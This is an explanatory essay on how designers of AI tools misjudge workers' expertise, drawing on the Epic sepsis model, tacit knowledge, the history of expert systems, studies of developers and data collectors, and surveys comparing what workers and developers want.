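# Expertise Misunderstanding in the Design of AI Tools for Skilled Work

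## What skilled workers know and how designers misjudge it

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs and can kill a patient within hours. Many American hospitals use software to catch it early. The most widely used program is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic supplies as part of its electronic record system. It computes a risk score from a patient's record and alerts doctors and nurses when the score passes a threshold. To build it, the developers marked the start of sepsis in each old record as the moment when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The program was therefore designed to predict the point at which a doctor had already recognised sepsis, although a doctor's task is to recognise it before anyone has begun to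 treat it.

A mismatch like this can result from an expertise misunderstanding, which is a mistaken belief, held by people who design, evaluate or deploy an AI tool, about what a worker's skill consists of or whether it is valid. The developer, who builds the tool, may hold this belief, and so may the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. Whatever Epic's staff believed, their design treats a treatment order as the beginning of the illness, although the order comes at the end of a stretch of skilled work.

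The term comes from Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, a paper that five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University posted in November 2025 and that the journal *Big Data & Society* has since published. They wrote about social workers, home health aides and schoolteachers in the United States, occupations with low pay and status that people long dismissed as "women's work". Expertise misunderstanding is one of six linked failures on their list. The other five are:

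- Managerial over worker needs: the tool serves the organisation's targets at the workers' expense.
- Design exclusion: developers leave workers out of the design, or rank their views below everyone else's.
- Inappropriate evaluation: the tests favour the tool and put the workers at a disadvantage.
- Forced use: workers have no power to refuse the tool.
- Unwarranted blame: workers take the blame for the tool's shortcomings.

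These failures reinforce one another. Managers who think a job is simple see little reason to consult the people who do it, so the tool fits the job badly. When it disappoints, they blame the staff, which seems to confirm their low opinion of them. Kawakami and colleagues support this account with a review of academic and other published literature that draws partly on their own field studies in public agencies, home care and classrooms. They chose the three occupations because they had already worked with people in them. Studying familiar occupations is a good way to learn how the failures connect, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

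Tools can also fit the work badly because of an organisation's priorities. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) repeats the common finding that developers often know little about the sectors they build for. But its close reading of incidents also found organisational priorities behind the problems, such as an emphasis on speed where workers needed explanations. Developers who know what workers need but build what the employer wants have not misunderstood the workers' expertise.

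### Knowledge that is hard to hand over

Designers misjudge skilled work partly because skilled people cannot tell developers everything they know. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The best-known account comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how she does it. A doctor who taps a patient's chest takes in the sound and feel of the tap together and weighs both against other tests. Polanyi thought textbook lists of symptoms were useless to a student who had not learned to apply them at the bedside.

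In Polanyi's explanation, a doctor attends to the disease by relying on many small clues, and if she attends to the clues themselves, they stop working as clues. An expert who has no good answer to "how did you know?" may therefore still have known. Polanyi thought such knowledge could still be studied. He wrote that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that this may help in training. But he thought these studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of combining them.

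In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He asked what truths a clever chess player knows that a stupid opponent does not. The opponent could memorize every rule and maxim the clever player taught him and still play badly, because he would not see which maxim fitted the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would raise the same problem, as would any maxim added after it. Similarly, a trainee barrister can recite all the standard advice on persuading juries and still fail to persuade one. Ryle allowed that one can in principle state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but knowing that statement is not the same as having the skill.

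Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the view of the "intellectualists", who say it is. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. But a beginner can learn this from an instructor who points at a swimmer, and still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists therefore add that the swimmer must grasp the fact in a special, practical way. This concession matters more to people who build tools than the dispute does, because it means that on either view a person can know the fact without having the skill.

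In research on organisations, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) makes a similar distinction between know-what and know-how. Know-what is the stated result of expert work, such as a diagnosis, and know-how is the practice by which the expert reaches and checks it.

Even where an expert can state a procedure, following it takes a different kind of skill. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied people trying to use a large photocopier with a computerised "expert help system". Its designers had assumed, as much of cognitive science did, that people act by carrying out a plan in their heads. Suchman argued that a plan does not determine what people do, because nobody can foresee the circumstances and so the plan has to be vague, and that it does not adequately describe what they did, because it leaves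 out the improvising. She compared a plan to a map, which can omit most of the detail because the traveller will also be able to look at the ground.

Delivery drivers can see problems on the street that a planned route misses. Tech Policy Press' *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* describes an Amazon driver who in 2019 got a route recommendation with no entry and no exit. He asked his colleagues whether to ignore the instructions, deliver the package and take an automatic citation, or to drive in circles for five hours and never deliver it. Over the next week, other drivers replied with nearly a hundred similar problems.

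Some researchers took the situated view much further and denied that symbol processing is central to intelligence. Vera and Simon disagreed in *Situated Action*. This dispute is about the nature of minds, and its outcome doesn't change the driver's problem.

### Labels, proxy targets and overrides

A machine-learning model is roughly a formula with many adjustable numbers. To build one that finds lung cancer on scans, developers collect thousands of old scans and label each "cancer" or "no cancer". These are the ground truth labels, which everyone treats as correct from then on. Training adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs match the labels as often as possible. The developers then test the model on labelled scans that they kept out of training.

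A common summary of the result is the "area under the curve", or AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient labelled as having the condition than to a randomly chosen patient labelled as not having it. Random guessing gets 50 per cent and a perfect ranking gets 100. The AUC measures agreement with the labels, so if the labels are wrong, a model can score well by making the same errors.

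The sepsis program shows how much measured performance can depend on the way a tool is tested. Epic reported an AUC of 76 to 83 per cent. Researchers at Michigan then used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health authorities use, and removed scores where the alert had come after a clinician stepped in. They found an AUC of 63 per cent on the records of 27,697 patients (the number given in a summary of the study by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute). The program was the same in both measurements, but the patients, the definition of a correct answer and the cutoff for when a prediction still counted were different.

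A proxy target is a recorded outcome that a model predicts in place of what the worker needs to know. Developers use proxies because that information is often missing from the data. Hospital databases, for example, record when antibiotics were ordered, but not exactly when a patient's sepsis began. Similarly, the child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts removal from the home as a stand-in for maltreatment. A proxy is different from a faulty label, which records the right outcome incorrectly, as when a radiologist misreads a scan. Even if every database entry is accurate, a model trained on a proxy can be of little use because it predicts something other than what the worker needs to know.

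An override is a worker's decision to act against a tool's recommendation, as when a driver leaves the suggested route or a doctor reads a sepsis alert and decides that the patient does not have sepsis. The consequences for the worker depend a good deal on rank. Kawakami and colleagues point out that American judges can ignore a defendant's computed risk score without fear for their jobs, while workers of lower status often cannot.

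### The beliefs that can be mistaken

Designers can hold several mistaken beliefs about skilled work, and a tool that avoids one can still rest on another. Perhaps the most natural is that the work is only its visible output. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) asked people to think aloud while they worked with AI agents, and graded the notebooks they produced. Participants with more expertise in the subject tended to produce somewhat more valid work and understand it better, but finish less of it. A manager who counted completed notebooks would have rated the experts below the novices. The links with validity and understanding were weak, and the notebooks alone did not clearly show who the experts were. Lebovitz and colleagues cite an older example, the drawings that engineers hand over, which leave out their workmanship and tricks of the trade.

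Designers can also misjudge a job by treating it as the sum of its tasks and building a tool for whichever task looks easiest to separate. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five physicians and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis program. They described diagnosis as four steps: forming hypotheses about the patient, ordering tests, revising the hypotheses as results come in, and deciding. The program addressed only the decision. Much of the difficulty lay earlier, in choosing what to look for with very little information, since a blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours. Alerts tended to arrive after the clinicians had made up their minds, and the clinicians found the program useless or even an intimidating competitor.

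Zhang and colleagues then built a prototype that shows how uncertain its prediction is and suggests which missing laboratory test would reduce the uncertainty most. Six clinicians tried it and liked it, which is evidence that it fits their work better, but not yet that patients would do better. The quality of a decision about whether a patient has sepsis depends on the hypotheses and tests that lead up to it, even though the decision looks like a separate task that a machine could take over.

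Elicitation is any method of getting experts to show or state what they know, including interviews, observation and labelling. Anyone who interviews experts and turns the answers into a program assumes that experts can state their rules. This belief is hard to shake because interviews nearly always produce some rules. But Polanyi noted that a person can have an entirely wrong idea of how he swims and still keep swimming.

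Longer interviews do not necessarily help. Suchman retells an exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had students write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood by it. The more accuracy and clarity he demanded, the more there was to write, until the students gave up and called the task impossible. In her reading, the students were creating this account as they wrote, rather than copying out a list that already existed in the speakers' heads, and each explanation required another.

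Machine learning seemed to let designers build tools without interviewing experts. Lebovitz and colleagues describe a renewed hope among AI's creators that they can bypass tacit knowledge, because a model infers how inputs lead to outputs. This hope is reasonable when the inputs include all the information the expert uses. Often they do not, and the tool then depends on a different mistaken belief, that records contain what workers know.

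A second Michigan study found that the sepsis program was no more accurate than a coin toss when it used only data from before a patient had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The record includes a doctor's order for a blood test, but it may not include what made the doctor uneasy enough to order it. The program had most likely been detecting doctors' suspicions from their orders and presenting them as predictions.

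Finally, some designers believe that disagreeing with a tool is an error. The Amazon driver faced an automatic citation whether or not the route made sense. Under such a rule, overrides are counted as workers' mistakes, and the people who could fix the tool never learn about its faults.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 228 critical care physicians made treatment decisions on six complex written cases, some of them with advice from an AI system. The system tended to do worse than the physicians. Those who got weak advice selectively adjusted it into better plans rather than simply ignoring it. A log that recorded only whether they had complied would have counted those improvements as departures from the advice.

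The same physicians, however, made less than optimal decisions more than half the time, and none of the forms of AI advice made a significant difference to the quality of their decisions. A developer's doubt about a worker's judgement is therefore a misunderstanding only if the judgement is sound, which has to be tested. Years of experience do not prove that it is, and neither do labels that come from the workers themselves. If a doctor's order marks the start of sepsis, for example, a case that every doctor missed is labelled as no sepsis, and the doctors look faultless. A fair test needs answers from another source, such as what later happened to the patient, or the verdict of specialists who review the case without knowing what the first doctor decided.

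## Expert systems built from interviews with specialists

In the 1980s, developers usually built AI tools for skilled work by asking a specialist how to do the work and turning the answers into rules. The resulting programs, called expert systems, gave advice in a narrow field, such as infections or machine faults, by applying the rules to the facts of a case. Large companies were enthusiastic about them. The chemical company DuPont projected that it would have more than 2,000 in place by 1991.

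The interviewer was called a knowledge engineer. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course on the history of computing, Daniel Roy describes how the knowledge engineer, often a graduate student, usually sat face to face with the expert and slowly turned the expert's complicated inferences into simple, mechanical rules. These rules made up the knowledge base, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them to each new case.

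Suppose a knowledge engineer interviews a mechanic about cars that won't start, and comes away with five rules:

1. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are bright, the starter motor is faulty.
3. If the engine turns over but does not start, and the fuel gauge reads empty, the car is out of fuel.
4. If the battery is flat, charge it.
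5. If the starter motor is faulty, replace it.

A driver reports that the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim. The inference engine compares these facts with the conditions of every rule. Only rule 1 matches, so it adds "the battery is flat" to the list of facts and checks the rules again. The new fact satisfies rule 4, and the program recommends charging the battery. This procedure is called forward chaining. Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections and prescribing treatment, mostly worked backwards. It started from a possible conclusion and looked for the facts that would establish it, prompting the doctor for any that were missing.

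An expert system can list the rules it used, so a mechanic who doubts its advice can see where it came from. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that expert systems did not hallucinate, provided that their facts and rules were correct and the inference engine was sound. Getting the rules right is difficult.

Another driver has an automatic car. The engine does not turn over and the headlights are bright, so rules 2 and 5 apply and the program recommends a new starter motor. But the gear lever is in Drive, and most automatic cars will not start unless it is in Park or Neutral. The mechanic would have moved the lever. He didn't mention it in the interview, perhaps because he checks it as he sits down and doesn't think of this as diagnosis. The inference engine applied the rules correctly, and its advice looks as certain as the advice about the flat battery.

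An expert system can do as well as a specialist on the cases its rules cover, yet fail completely on a case just outside them. Builders called this falling off the "knowledge cliff". A mechanic's competence declines more gradually on unfamiliar problems because he can fall back on a general understanding of cars. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explained that programs like Mycin mostly used canned problem-solving tactics rather than first principles, and that their knowledge bases often did not specify their own limits.

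The knowledge engineer can add the gear lever to rule 2. But a corroded cable or an anti-theft device that does not recognise the key can produce the same symptoms. A rule with two conditions leaves out everything else about the car. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, too many to ask the mechanic about.

### Forsythe among the knowledge engineers

Builders called the slow part of the job the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck". The usual explanation, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also gives, is that experts often could not articulate the tacit knowledge behind their judgements, and that turning what they did articulate into formal rules took a great deal of joint work. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe thought the interviewers were also part of the problem.

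Forsythe, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory in 1987–88, observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reported that they used the word "work" very selectively. When they described their own jobs, they left out social and organisational activity and the maintenance that kept their laboratories running. Nokia's *Panel on Knowledge Engineering* (1989) similarly describes the job as the art of building complex programs and an extension of the art of programming.

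Forsythe argued that knowledge engineers were as selective in studying experts as they were in describing their own work. An engineer who does not count an afternoon spent restoring a crashed computer as part of his work has little reason to ask a doctor about the phone calls she makes to find a missing test result. The program then includes how the doctor reasons about the result but not how she obtains it.

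Knowledge engineers also had a narrow idea of knowledge. In Roy's summary of her findings, they thought it was almost obvious what knowledge is. They saw it as something experts have and novices lack, held in the expert's head as rules that apply everywhere. Social scientists thought that knowledge depends heavily on the situation, and that much of it belongs to the organisation and culture around the expert. At a garage, for example, the receptionist may know that a certain customer always leaves his lights on, and the mechanic may know to ask her. An interview with the mechanic about batteries could easily miss this.

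Forsythe also criticised the reliance on interviews, which reveal only what experts are aware of knowing. An anthropologist would also watch them at work and compare what they did with what they had said. Most of the systems drew on a single expert, whose answers the builders took to represent the whole field. This saved time, but it hid disagreements between experts and built any bad habits the chosen expert had into the rules.

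Later research on workplaces supports her on the value of observation. According to Simonsen (1997), a major point of such research is that what people do at work differs from how they describe it. *Studying technology use as social practice* notes that careful observation in health care had shown many supposedly individual tasks to be collaborative. *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), a report on software for maritime surveyors, concludes that even a few days of watching them could have saved developers many hours. That estimate was made in hindsight, and a full ethnography would take far longer.

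It is harder to show that the builders' beliefs caused their systems to fail. Forsythe's informants saw the knowledge cliff as a purely technical problem, and she argued that their unspoken assumptions contributed to it. Fieldwork can show that builders held a narrow view of work and that their systems broke down in real situations. To show firmly that the first caused the second, researchers would want to compare, for example, two teams building the same system, one from interviews alone and the other after watching the experts.

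### Who was to blame when doctors did not use the systems

Roy notes that users resisted expert systems even though many of the systems performed very well technically. In "Blaming the User in Medical Informatics", Forsythe argued that when medical systems went unused, their builders blamed the users. The essay is the first in Forsythe and Hess's *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2002), which her colleagues compiled after her death in 1997.

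If doctors' stubbornness is blamed for a system's disuse, the remedy is training or persuasion, and nobody re-examines the design or finds out what the doctors needed. A program that reaches the right diagnosis on a written case may still not be useful on a ward, because in the written case someone else has already picked out the relevant facts and typed them in. A doctor on a busy ward may have no time to type, or may need help choosing the facts. But doctors can also ignore a good tool out of habit, so disuse alone does not prove that the builders misunderstood the work.

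James Fleck's *Knowing Engineers?* responded to Forsythe's portrait of the engineers, and she replied in "STS (Re)constructs Anthropology" (STS is science and technology studies). Her title indicates that the argument had by then become partly about anthropology and how neighbouring scholars understood it. A reader who summarised the collection for AcaWiki, a site for notes on academic work, found her "an unabashedly critical scholar" in this exchange. A critical observer may notice what engineers leave out more readily than what they get right, which is a reason to check her account against those of people who built the systems.

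### The builders' beliefs and the limits of rules

Roy accepts most of Forsythe's observations but explains them differently. He thinks the engineers' narrow idea of knowledge came from their tools, because people who can store only if-then rules come to think of knowledge as whatever fits into one. He notes that other AI researchers had a more careful view, citing a 1993 article in which Randall Davis and colleagues described a knowledge representation as a surrogate for the real thing that unavoidably omits some of it. Roy concludes that an expert uses innumerable representations, which expert systems tried to compress into one, and that a program with true expertise would need common sense and something like life experience.

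This objection explains some failures better than others. A mechanic may recognise a failing starter motor by its sound, and no rule he could dictate would let someone else hear the difference. But a rule can easily include the position of the gear lever. The program lacked it because nobody had asked about it or watched the mechanic get into a car. The builders of a rule-based system could also have consulted several experts and used methods other than interviews. *How to apply the anthropological technique of participant observation to knowledge acquisition* (Meyer, 1992) described how a knowledge engineer could use observation to learn about a field before the first interview, pick up experts' unconscious behaviour and study how people become experts. Meyer worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and was writing for people who built expert systems, so the alternative was available within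 the field.

Some of the strongest criticism came from insiders such as William Clancey, who had built medical teaching programs that drew on expert-system research. By the time of his position statement, Clancey (1993) had rejected the idea that a knowledge base copies something in the expert's head. He thought his colleagues had seen rules stored in a computer's memory and begun to explain people as if they, too, retrieved stored rules and matched them to situations. He proposed that a knowledge base is a model of some part of the world, such as a disease or an electronic circuit, and that the expert is an informant about how that part behaves.

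One of his examples was a favourite story at SUMEX-AIM, a computing facility at Stanford. Its computer crashed every October when the first rains wet the phone lines to Santa Cruz, which then flooded the machine with spurious interrupt signals. Swapping circuit boards would not have helped, and a diagnostic program based on the computer's blueprints could not have found the cause. People who had been there in previous years could find it, because they knew the machine's history and surroundings as well as its design.

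Clancey therefore advised builders to record the cases on which a model fails and show them to users as the model's boundaries. The program should warn users when it can detect that a case is an exception. This would soften the knowledge cliff, but only for exceptions that show up in the program's inputs. A program that never receives the gear lever's position cannot detect an exception that depends on it. Clancey also wanted engineers to design tools in the workplace with workers and social scientists. He later stopped developing tutoring tools and began working with social scientists himself.

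Philip Agre, who received his doctorate from MIT in 1988, came to similar doubts through research on planning, a different branch of AI. He wanted examples of real-life planning, so he filled notebooks with incidents from his daily life, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. After a couple of years, he no longer believed that planning described everyday activity well. He still needed a working program for his dissertation, and he tried to find one that fitted what he had seen.

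Agre found it very hard to explain his doubts to colleagues. In AI, "planning" referred to a particular family of programs, but people also used the word for any orderly behaviour. When Agre denied that people work like the programs, others thought he was denying that their behaviour has any order. "Knowledge" also had both a narrow and a broad meaning. Critics of the field's methods were told to build a better system first. Agre did not think his colleagues were fools or conspirators. His own training had been so thorough that he at first read philosophy as if every text described the workings of a machine.

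His story partly supports Roy's objection, since the technical methods did shape what researchers could imagine. It also supports Forsythe, because the resulting beliefs kept researchers from looking for other methods. Clancey and Agre were both describing a view they had abandoned, and colleagues who still held it might have described it more favourably. But both knew the practice from the inside, so it is hard to argue that they misunderstood the technology.

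### What machine learning changed

With machine learning, the mechanic no longer has to state his rules, because a program can learn from the garage's repair records. If the records include the position of the gear lever and enough cases in which it mattered, the program can learn the exception even though nobody mentioned it. But the reasons for a recommendation are usually harder to trace than a short chain of rules.

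Language models have eased another part of the bottleneck. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* explains, most explicit human knowledge is in written text, and until recently no one could extract it at scale. A language model could probably supply the advice about the gear lever, since it is in most owners' manuals, but what the receptionist knows about the customer who leaves his lights on is probably not written down anywhere.

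*What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers define experts, finds that much work on eliciting expert knowledge still treats this knowledge as a discrete thing to extract from a person and put into a system. Forsythe described the same view in 1993.

Someone still has to choose the labels. Suppose the developer of the car program uses the garage's invoices and labels the replaced part as the fault. When a mechanic just moves the gear lever to Park and sends the driver away, there is no invoice, so the case is missing from the data. When a careless mechanic replaces a working starter motor, he puts the lever in Park while he works, so the car starts afterwards. The invoice then records a faulty starter motor and a successful repair. A program trained on such records would learn to recommend new starter motors for cars left in Drive, and it would score well when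 tested on the garage's other invoices.

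## What developers say about the workers they build for

*The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) reports interviews with 68 AI developers who depended on records collected by other people. The developers attributed poor data to the collectors' poor work practices, but it can have other causes. If a garage's records list many unnecessary starter motors, for example, the mechanic may be careless or dishonest. But the invoice may have no space for a repair that needs no parts, or nobody may have told the mechanic that a program would one day learn from what he wrote.

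### Field experts as data collectors

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan studied developers building for low-resource settings, where domain experts such as farmers and radiologists do much of the work of creating a dataset. They found that the developers typecast these experts as data collectors and gave them repeatable, standardised tasks.

Suppose a team wants a program that recognises a crop disease from photographs of leaves. An experienced farmer could tell them that by the time the leaves have spots, it is too late to save the plant, so the program should predict something else. If her job is to upload forty photographs a day, she has no occasion to mention this, and the team never learns that it chose a poor target.

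Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan describe four ways developers thought of the experts: as corrupt, lazy, non-compliant, and the "dataset itself". The first three are at least faults a person can have, and a developer who suspects them can ask the person for an explanation, which would make no sense with a dataset.

Developers who held these views turned to disciplinary measures, hoping that tighter management of the experts would improve the data. *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (2020), which comes from a separate project, describes one form of monitoring. Its AI system labels community health workers as diligent or non-diligent based on suspicious patterns in the data they enter. In February and March 2021, the researchers compared these labels with the judgments of human monitors, who had travelled to remote areas to watch the health workers.

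The comparison exposed faults in the system as well as in the workers. The monitors found some cases of non-diligence that nobody could have detected from the data. The researchers also had to rewrite their rule for haemoglobin, a blood measurement, because it had not accounted for readings coming in discrete steps. A coarse instrument makes honest readings repeat, so they can look like numbers a lazy worker invented. The researchers warned that the monitors could be wrong too, since they watched for limited periods and might not be diligent themselves.

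Developers are sometimes right to suspect data collectors. But the researchers could correct the haemoglobin rule because they had sent people to look. A team that relied only on the score might have disciplined workers for reporting what their instruments showed.

Bad data has other explanations, and some involve the developers themselves. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several African countries. Of these, 92 per cent had experienced a "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes trouble later in the project. The researchers blamed conventional practices that undervalue data quality, and thought that developers could often have avoided the cascades. Cascades are also delayed and hard to see. By the time a model fails, the developer may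 have forgotten giving the data collectors hurried instructions, and see only the odd records.

The way a project organises data collection can also prevent people from doing it well. In *Rethinking rigor, knowledge hierarchies, and deskilled data collectors*, McLellan and Eyre examine agricultural research in which faraway scientists design a household survey and recruit supposedly unskilled field officers to carry it out. The protocols are meant to limit the need for skill. McLellan and Eyre argue that this harms the data and devalues the officers' work. For example, an officer may see that a question about "the household's field" makes no sense in a village where several families share land. If the protocol forbids her to change it, she must write down an answer she knows is meaningless.

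Workers may also have little reason to record data carefully. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that developers should account for the surplus labour that goes into AI models. A nurse may have to fill in extra forms after a full day's clinic for a program that may never help her patients. She could reasonably hurry through them, but a developer who sees only the forms might call her lazy.

Disciplinary measures could make this worse, because experts have even less chance to point out what is wrong when a team responds to bad data by simplifying the task and tightening supervision. Kawakami and colleagues describe workers who take the blame for a tool's failures after an organisation has adopted it, but the developers in these interviews were blaming workers before the tool was finished.

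Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed developers, not the workers they described. The interviews are good evidence of what developers believe, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are false. To find out whether a particular farmer was lazy or had been given a hopeless task, one would need to talk to her and check some of her records against the field. We also can't determine from 68 interviews how common these attitudes are among developers in general, or among those who build for wealthy hospitals and law firms.

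### Who counts as an expert in machine-learning papers

Published papers give a broader but less candid view of how developers use experts. For *What Makes An Expert?*, Mark Díaz of Google Research and Angela Smith of the University of Texas at Austin searched the titles of more than six million computer-science publications for phrases such as "domain expert", "human expert" and "non expert". They kept 112 papers that described the development of all or part of a machine-learning system, and recorded how each paper defined expertise and what the experts or non-experts did.

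Of the 112 papers, 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or a non-expert. The details of the study often hinted at the criteria, but in 29 papers there was not enough detail even to guess. Papers that did give a basis for expertise most often used a profession or qualification, and less often experience on the job.

The word "expert" covered people with very different levels of experience. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate, while another paper used engineers who had maintained machines for more than ten years. When experts supply the ground truth labels, readers need to know how experienced they were, because a program that agrees with experts 95 per cent of the time may be agreeing with students.

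The review also counted the roles that experts played. A paper could appear under several roles:

| What the experts did | Instances |
|---|---:|
| Supplied data for training or testing, such as labels | 37 |
| Let researchers observe or record them | 8 |
| Wrote official sources from which developers extracted data | 7 |
| Explained or defined something, or checked a component | 32 |
| Advised on the problem or its setting | 18 |
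| Helped decide what the system should do or how it should work | 4 |

Experts supplied data or served as informants in 84 instances and advised or helped with the design in 22. Díaz and Smith separately counted the stages of development in which experts took part. In only four instances did experts help formulate the problem, which means deciding what the system should predict and how people should use it. Only 18 papers involved experts in more than one stage.

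This division of labour is risky because even careful labelling may not fix a mistake in how the problem was defined. A doctor who labels old records for a sepsis program can correct individual entries, but unless someone asks her about the plan, she can't object that a treatment order is a poor marker for the start of the illness.

Some of the researchers wanted more than textbook knowledge. One team asked clinicians who had managed patients with sepsis to make decisions in simulations, and told them to rely on their experience rather than medical guidelines. This is a sensible way to elicit know-how, although a simulation still reduces it to a series of recorded choices.

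An earlier version of the review, Díaz and Smith's *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023), had similar findings. Of the 96 papers it examined, 38 gave no criteria for expertise. Only two papers involved an expert in decisions about what the system should do or how it should perform. Both versions relied on the same bibliography, so they are not independent evidence.

The search probably missed some of the better examples, because a team that designed an alert with nurses might put "nurses" in the title and never use the phrase "domain expert". A developer may also have talked to a radiologist every week for a year but mentioned only the labels in the paper, because reviewers at a machine-learning conference care about those. The counts still show what researchers thought worth reporting, but they probably understate how much experts contributed.

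Most of the papers covered professions with fairly good pay and status. Kawakami and colleagues argue that low status may make it easier to ignore what workers know, but researchers used even doctors and engineers mainly as sources of data.

Valuing experts does not solve the problem either. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnographic study of a team building a system with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The team valued its experts, who were motivated to take part. But the experts contributed partly by writing short responses in a simulator, and they said these responses did not fully express their deeper reasoning about teaching. The team was also short of resources.

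Short answers are easy to store and compare, so a team with little time has a good reason to ask teachers for them. A short answer records what a teacher would say to a pupil, but not what she noticed about the pupil or which replies she rejected. The result can be much the same as if the developers had believed that teaching consists of giving short answers, even though none of them did.

### What workers and developers want from the same tool

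In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers and 197 developers the same questions, which interviews and papers do not do. They asked what an AI system should be like when it helps with a particular task, such as drafting a report. The questions covered twelve traits, and participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5. One question was whether the system should be imaginative and offer new ideas or be practical and stick to familiar approaches.

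The 171 tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The researchers kept only tasks that at least three workers said they knew very well. This was sensible, since a survey about unfamiliar work would have collected guesses from both sides.

Developers favoured systems that were polite, strict and imaginative, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. Workers often thought the developers' choices caused friction or rigidity. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to the individual.

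Ranjit and colleagues then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imitate workers and developers and extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. To check that their findings didn't depend on simulated people, they repeated the comparison with the human answers alone. The clearest difference, that developers wanted politeness while workers wanted straightforwardness, was almost unchanged. The human and simulated answers differed more on some other traits, including whether a system should be precise or simple.

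The study defined "developer" broadly. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Developers had to use AI at least weekly, hold a non-managerial job in coding, technical writing or systems administration, and work mainly in engineering or research. Most had jobs in software, data, IT infrastructure or machine learning. Someone who maintains a company's servers and uses a chatbot to write scripts could qualify without ever having built an AI tool for anyone else, let alone for the occupation in question.

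Developers can also have different preferences from workers without misunderstanding their expertise. A developer may want a polite assistant because customers complain about rude ones, without any mistaken belief about how a lawyer drafts a contract. The survey asked developers what they would want from the system. Asking them to predict the workers' answers would be more revealing, because a wrong prediction would show that they had misjudged the workers. Even that would only measure whether they knew the workers' preferences, and workers can prefer a tool that does not help them do better work.

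### Matching the ratings to workplace incidents

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, by Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, used the same ratings to explain why AI systems go wrong at work. Its two main figures are striking. Of 214 workplace incidents, 83.6 per cent involved a mismatch between the system's traits and those that workers wanted, and the researchers attributed 73.6 per cent of the mismatched cases to developers. They reached these figures in five steps:

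1. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, read news reports about 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. It classified 286 of them as workplace incidents.
2. The model looked for the 171 surveyed tasks in those reports. It found at least one task in each of 214 incidents. Because an incident can involve several tasks, there were 482 "task occurrences" in all.
3. For each occurrence, the model judged whether the system had shown an unwanted trait, such as being too imaginative. It also judged whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait.
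4. The researchers counted a mismatch if workers preferred the opposite trait and the model judged that it would have prevented the incident. This gave 378 mismatched occurrences in 179 incidents.
5. They attributed a mismatch to developers if the surveyed developers, unlike the workers, had favoured the trait that the system showed.

The 83.6 per cent is 179 divided by 214. The other figure, 73.6 per cent, does not quite match the paper's own counts, which assign 293 of the 378 mismatched occurrences, or 77.5 per cent, to developers.

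An incident counts if there is a mismatch on any one of the twelve trait pairs, so a high total is easy to reach. Suppose that each pair has a 14 per cent chance of a mismatch, independently of the others. The chance that none of the twelve produces one is 0.86¹², or about 0.164, so the chance of at least one mismatch is about 83.6 per cent, the same as the study's figure. A system could therefore fit the workers' wishes on each trait 86 per cent of the time and still usually fail on at least one.

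There are more than twelve chances for a mismatch, because the incidents involve 2.25 task occurrences on average and a mismatch in any of them counts. With 27 independent chances, a rate of 6.5 per cent for each would produce the same total.

This calculation does not show that the result was an accident, because the real mismatches were neither equally common nor independent. The most common mismatch, a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", appeared in 58.8 per cent of the mismatched occurrences. That is about 222 of the 482 task occurrences, or 46 per cent. The next most common, a system that was simple rather than insightful, appeared in 26.9 per cent of the mismatched occurrences.

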